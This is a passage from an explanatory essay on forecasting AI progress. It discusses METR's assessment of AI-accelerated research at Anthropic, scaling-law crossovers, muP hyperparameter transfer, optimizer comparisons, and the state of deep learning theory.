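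The source of progress affects which policies make sense. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict algorithmic research, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, the cap would remain effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Under the same assumption, a plan to let training runs grow while holding back algorithms would be harder to carry out, because larger runs would keep making new algorithms easier to find.

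### What Anthropic's acceleration adds

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, the estimate is 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

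The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

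Still, the result counts against the view that software progress merely follows training compute. In the two-method example, steady growth in compute produces steady growth in the measured gain, so an old scale-dependent idea can't suddenly double the pace unless compute speeds up too. Something else must have improved faster, whether algorithms, data, reinforcement learning or the tuning of existing methods.

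Under the usual accounting, if total progress doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, software progress must more than double. If compute and software each supplied one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units would require three from software, triple its old rate. If software had supplied two units and compute one, software would have to rise to five, or 2.5 times its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the same range, about 2.5x to 3x. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

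None of this evidence measures what Anthropic could achieve with fixed compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. New methods that depend on scale might also have caused part of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

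Training compute also excludes most of the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

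software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. Anthropic would need about 7.4 times as much labor to triple the pace of software progress through labor alone. If R&D compute grew in proportion, tripling both would be enough. METR's result is compatible with either scenario, and the two lead to very different forecasts if chips run short. With R&D compute fixed, ten times as much labor would speed up software progress by about 3.5x, and each further doubling of the pace would require multiplying labor by 3.5. The formula may be too optimistic about fixed compute, because it ignores ideas whose value is apparent only in large runs. It could be too pessimistic if AI systems become much better than people at choosing experiments.

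## What theory and small experiments can predict about large models

A lab can choose the best of twenty small models by training them all and comparing their errors on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. Xiao calls this method simple, reliable, cheap and well grounded in theory. A validation set can still measure the error of a very large model, but a lab that can afford only one training run has no other model of that size to compare it with. Researchers would have to train a model with 100 billion parameters twice, for example, to test directly whether to limit the size of its gradients to 1 or to 2.

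Researchers used to test an idea on CIFAR-10 and, if it worked, move up to ImageNet, where they could still retune the settings. For language models, Xiao describes testing an idea at larger and larger scales until it fails or the evidence is good enough to bet on. Judging one idea this way may take weeks, more than 100 GPUs and a group of researchers.

Poor tuning can hide the value of a good idea or make a weak one look better than it is, so Xiao argues that the field should give at least as much credit for showing that an existing idea works at scale as for proposing a new one and testing it on small models. He also warns that researchers who pursue only what works in small models may miss ideas like the vision transformer, an image model whose strengths show mainly at large scale. A forecaster who counts promising papers will include some gains that vanish at scale and overlook some of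 the most valuable ideas because they look unremarkable in small models.

### Why Xiao expects crossovers

Xiao's argument starts from how many choices a training recipe contains. For a standard transformer, he approximates compute as

f ≈ 72 × width² × depth × tokens

where width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token and depth is the number of layers. A scaling rule sets the width, depth, number of tokens, batch size, learning rate and weight decay for each compute budget. The formula removes one degree of freedom, which leaves five. Every rule produces its own curve of loss against compute, and the ideal rule would give the lowest achievable loss at every budget. Researchers rely on rules of thumb and limited experiments, so they have probably not found the ideal rule, and Xiao sees little hope that they will. He concludes that another curve can probably cross any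 curve they observe, as Chinchilla's crossed Kaplan's.

The curves are likely to cross because researchers do most of their tuning at small scale. If they have found the best possible settings at 1 exaflop, no other rule can beat those settings there, so a rule that beats them at 1,000 exaflops must catch up somewhere in between. A better rule might instead win at every budget, in which case the curves would never cross and small tests would pick the right rule. Tuning at several scales, as Lourie and colleagues did, reduces the risk of picking the wrong one because it shows how the best settings change with scale.

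If a better recipe overtakes the one a forecast is based on, the forecaster's error is fairly benign. Suppose a recipe's curve correctly predicts a loss of 2.40 at some future budget, but by then a better recipe reaches 2.35. The forecast was too pessimistic about the field. Developers can always go back to the old recipe, so if its curve is correct, they should do at least that well. Such crossovers alone are no reason to expect progress to fall below the trend.

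The curve for a fixed recipe can also be too optimistic, which is the more worrying error. Xiao trained six-layer models with widths from 128 to 6,144, all with the same learning rate and number of steps. Loss improved with scale until about 100 exaflops, where the model of width 3,072 did worse than the trend from the smaller models. Its loss had spiked early in training and then recovered.

### Two crossovers with known causes

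Xiao first fixed the spike with QK-norm, which normalizes two of the signals inside the model's attention layers. This made the scaling curve smooth again, but the learning rate, which he had held at 2/1,024 for every model, was still wrong. Setting it to 2/width instead gave nearly identical results up to a width of 1,024, though the constant rate was perhaps slightly better. Beyond that width, 2/width did better by a growing margin, with or without QK-norm, and it reduced the instability when QK-norm was absent. A smooth scaling curve is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is well tuned.

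Theory can explain why the learning rate should fall with width. Each unit in a layer sums signals from all the units in the layer below. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. These changes line up with the incoming signals, so their effects add up. If the width doubles and the learning rate stays the same, each update changes the layer's output about twice as much. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the change the same size.

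This reasoning is part of Maximal Update Parametrization, or muP, a theory of how settings should change with width so that every layer keeps learning at a steady pace. With muP, researchers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. The theorist Jamie Simon, in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge. The test is informative only if engineers know how material properties change with size. Simon says practitioners used muP heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

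The other crossover shows where muP stops working. Under muP, weight decay stays constant as width grows. Xiao tuned a muP recipe at a width of 512 and compared it with one that made both learning rate and weight decay inversely proportional to width. With all models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the muP recipe did better at small scale but worse at larger scale.

The likely reason is that muP assumes a fixed number of training steps. At constant depth, doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters. If the number of tokens grows in proportion and the batch size stays fixed, the number of steps quadruples too. The same weight decay then acts on the weights four times as often, and Xiao found that it kept them too small throughout training. The mathematics of muP covers the case where only width grows, but developers usually increase depth, batch size and training length as well.

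Even if settings transferred perfectly from small models to large ones, labs would still have to choose between optimizers, architectures and mixtures of data. Sometimes they need to know how much better one option is, as well as which is better, for example when they weigh a small model trained for unusually long, which takes less compute to run, against a larger one trained compute-optimally.

### The optimizer dispute

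AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo multiply the gradients by matrices to account for how the parameters in a layer relate to one another. Their developers have often reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested these claims on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They compared eleven optimizers, tuning each optimizer's settings one at a time and repeating the process until nothing improved. This took too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated the best settings from smaller models. The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion.

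Weak baselines explained many of the larger claimed speedups. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. A researcher who stops both runs early to save compute may therefore pick the worse optimizer.

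In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the shrinking advantage came from poor scaling rules. They worked out how muP applies to each optimizer and made weight decay inversely proportional to width, a rule they credit to Xiao. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed close to 1.4x as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were kept constant across model sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared. When Muon used a scaling rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1x.

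Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, one of the lower published estimates, a 2% change in loss is worth about 40% of the compute:

change in compute ≈ 2% / 0.05 = 40%

The whole 1.4x advantage is then worth less than 2% of the loss, and a slightly wrong learning rate can hide it.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the later one to settle the matter. The 1.1x figure comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, and Wen and colleagues used batches at least three times as large. They had also adjusted their settings for scale, but by a different method. Qiu, Chen and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of their largest models and found no improvement. This is good evidence that their rule works at 1.4 billion parameters, which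 is also roughly the size at which Blue lost its lead to Red. Qiu, Chen and colleagues warn that muP fits SOAP badly in some forms, and that the learning rate may need further correction when width grows more than tenfold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon, so the optimizer works in very large models, but its speed-up there is unknown without a matching AdamW run.

The dispute also affects how forecasters measure algorithmic progress. Muon's compute-equivalent gain holds steady under one scaling rule and fades under another, so some gains that seem to depend on scale may instead depend on how well researchers tuned the settings.

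### Loss curves that coincide

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a test that might show a scaling rule is going wrong before anyone pays for a large run. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and on records of chess games. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each model's loss, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of different sizes fell on top of one another.

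The Chinchilla law, with its model-size term A/Nᵅ and data term B/Dᵝ, shows why. With compute fixed, the product of N and D is fixed too, and the loss is lowest when

α·A/Nᵅ = β·B/Dᵝ

At the end of compute-optimal training, the data term is therefore α/β times the model-size term, however large the model is. Call this ratio r. After a fraction x of training, the model has seen xD tokens, so its data term is x^(−β) times the final value. The loss above the irreducible level, divided by its final value, is

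(1 + r·x^(−β)) / (1 + r)

N has dropped out, so models of every size follow the same curve. For example, if α and β were both 0.5, every model's excess loss a quarter of the way through training would be 1.5 times its final value.

This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but most developers lower the rate during training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues extended it with a simple model in which random noise in the updates adds to the loss in proportion to the learning rate. The noise relative to the loss depended on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size, so the curves still coincided, and they matched more closely than with a constant rate. Over much of the later part of training, models of different sizes differed by less than repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds, a result the researchers call supercollapse. Dividing by each run's own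 final loss cancels much of the random variation that affects the whole run.

The normalized curves stopped matching when the models were scaled badly. In a simpler type of network, the researchers replaced muP with a constant learning rate, and the curves separated even among small models whose final losses were virtually identical under the two rules. Someone who compared only final losses at small scale could have missed this problem. In the chess models, they increased the data too fast as model size grew, and the curves for larger models shifted downward.

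If this holds for large language models, it could give warning of some crossovers. It would not replace comparing recipes, because two recipes can each produce matching curves but differ in final loss. According to the formula, training every model for twice the optimal time changes r by the same amount at every size, so the curves still coincide. The test can therefore reveal that data is growing at the wrong rate, but it cannot distinguish 20 tokens per parameter from 40. The researchers call their small experiments a proof of concept. They mostly varied width, and they still had to estimate the irreducible loss, which is hard to do from small runs.

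### A model simple enough to solve

Xiao has also worked on predicting scaling laws from mathematics. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) study a form of linear regression with three parameters: the complexity of the data, the complexity of the target the model has to learn, and model size. Training uses each example once, as in Xiao's skydiving regime. The model is simple enough that they could calculate its loss throughout training and derive the best size for any compute budget.

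"4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws" finds four main phases, one of which splits into three and another into two. In some phases, the model's capacity or the way it represents its inputs determines the compute-optimal curve, and the training algorithm has little or no effect. In others, noise from the algorithm matters, and a different algorithm could change the curve. If real language models behave similarly, whether a better optimizer improves the slope of a scaling law may depend on the data as well as the optimizer.

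Across a large part of the diagram, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, whatever the exact complexity of the data and target. This agrees with Chinchilla's rule. In one simulation, the measured exponent for model size was 0.51 or 0.53, depending on the method, against a predicted 0.5. The exponent for loss was 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. The simulations used the same simple model as the theory, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show that it describes transformers.

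Forecasters should be cautious about extrapolating straight-line fits, because the measured exponent in models of finite size drifts towards its final value. Near the boundary between two phases, this drift can continue over an extremely long range of compute. A fit could therefore match all the available runs and still have the wrong slope for the next ones.

### The case for a theory, and the doubts

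Older deep learning theory tried to prove limits on the gap between training and test loss by showing that networks were simple in some sense, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels. The networks memorized the labels, taking only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true ones. Since the same networks and training methods could either generalize or memorize, no limit based only on the network and the training method could explain why they usually generalize. Xiao's argument also implies that even a successful theory of that gap would be of little use for forecasting single-pass pretraining, where the gap is close to zero.

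In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a more useful theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict overall quantities such as loss, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They point to solvable models, regularities such as scaling laws, and muP. They also describe a common belief among theorists that large networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. If that is true, small and large models approximate the same object, which would give a firmer basis for predicting large models from small experiments.

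They acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict a scaling law's exponent in advance from the data and architecture. They also acknowledge that the mathematics behind muP concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why settings transfer so well between the finite models people train. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) likewise describes a substantial gap between what theorists can prove and what works in practice.

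The LessWrong blogger wants more investment in theory but thinks learning mechanics has become uninteresting because its goals have become too modest. The same blogger's *Quick Paper Review* reports widespread pessimism about deep learning theory, including among the people who build the models. Dmitry Vaintrob objects in a comment that physicists before the Second World War also had only partial tools for understanding the Sun, and that combining and refining those tools eventually worked.

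The blogger replies that those physicists already knew what the Sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from, while deep learning theory has nothing comparable. A closer parallel may be Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Sun was about 20 million years old. He didn't know about nuclear energy, so refining the physics he had would not have corrected his answer. After more reading, the blogger softened a little in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* and found some work on infinitely wide and deep networks more interesting than expected.

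Forecasters need less from a theory than the blogger does. A better account of how learning rate and weight decay should change with scale would make small experiments more reliable, even if it explained nothing about intelligence. In the interview with Imbue, Simon says large labs already have big teams measuring how each setting should change with the others, and he regards their results as an early form of theory. But forecasters still have to find the slope of the loss curve by training models and measuring it.
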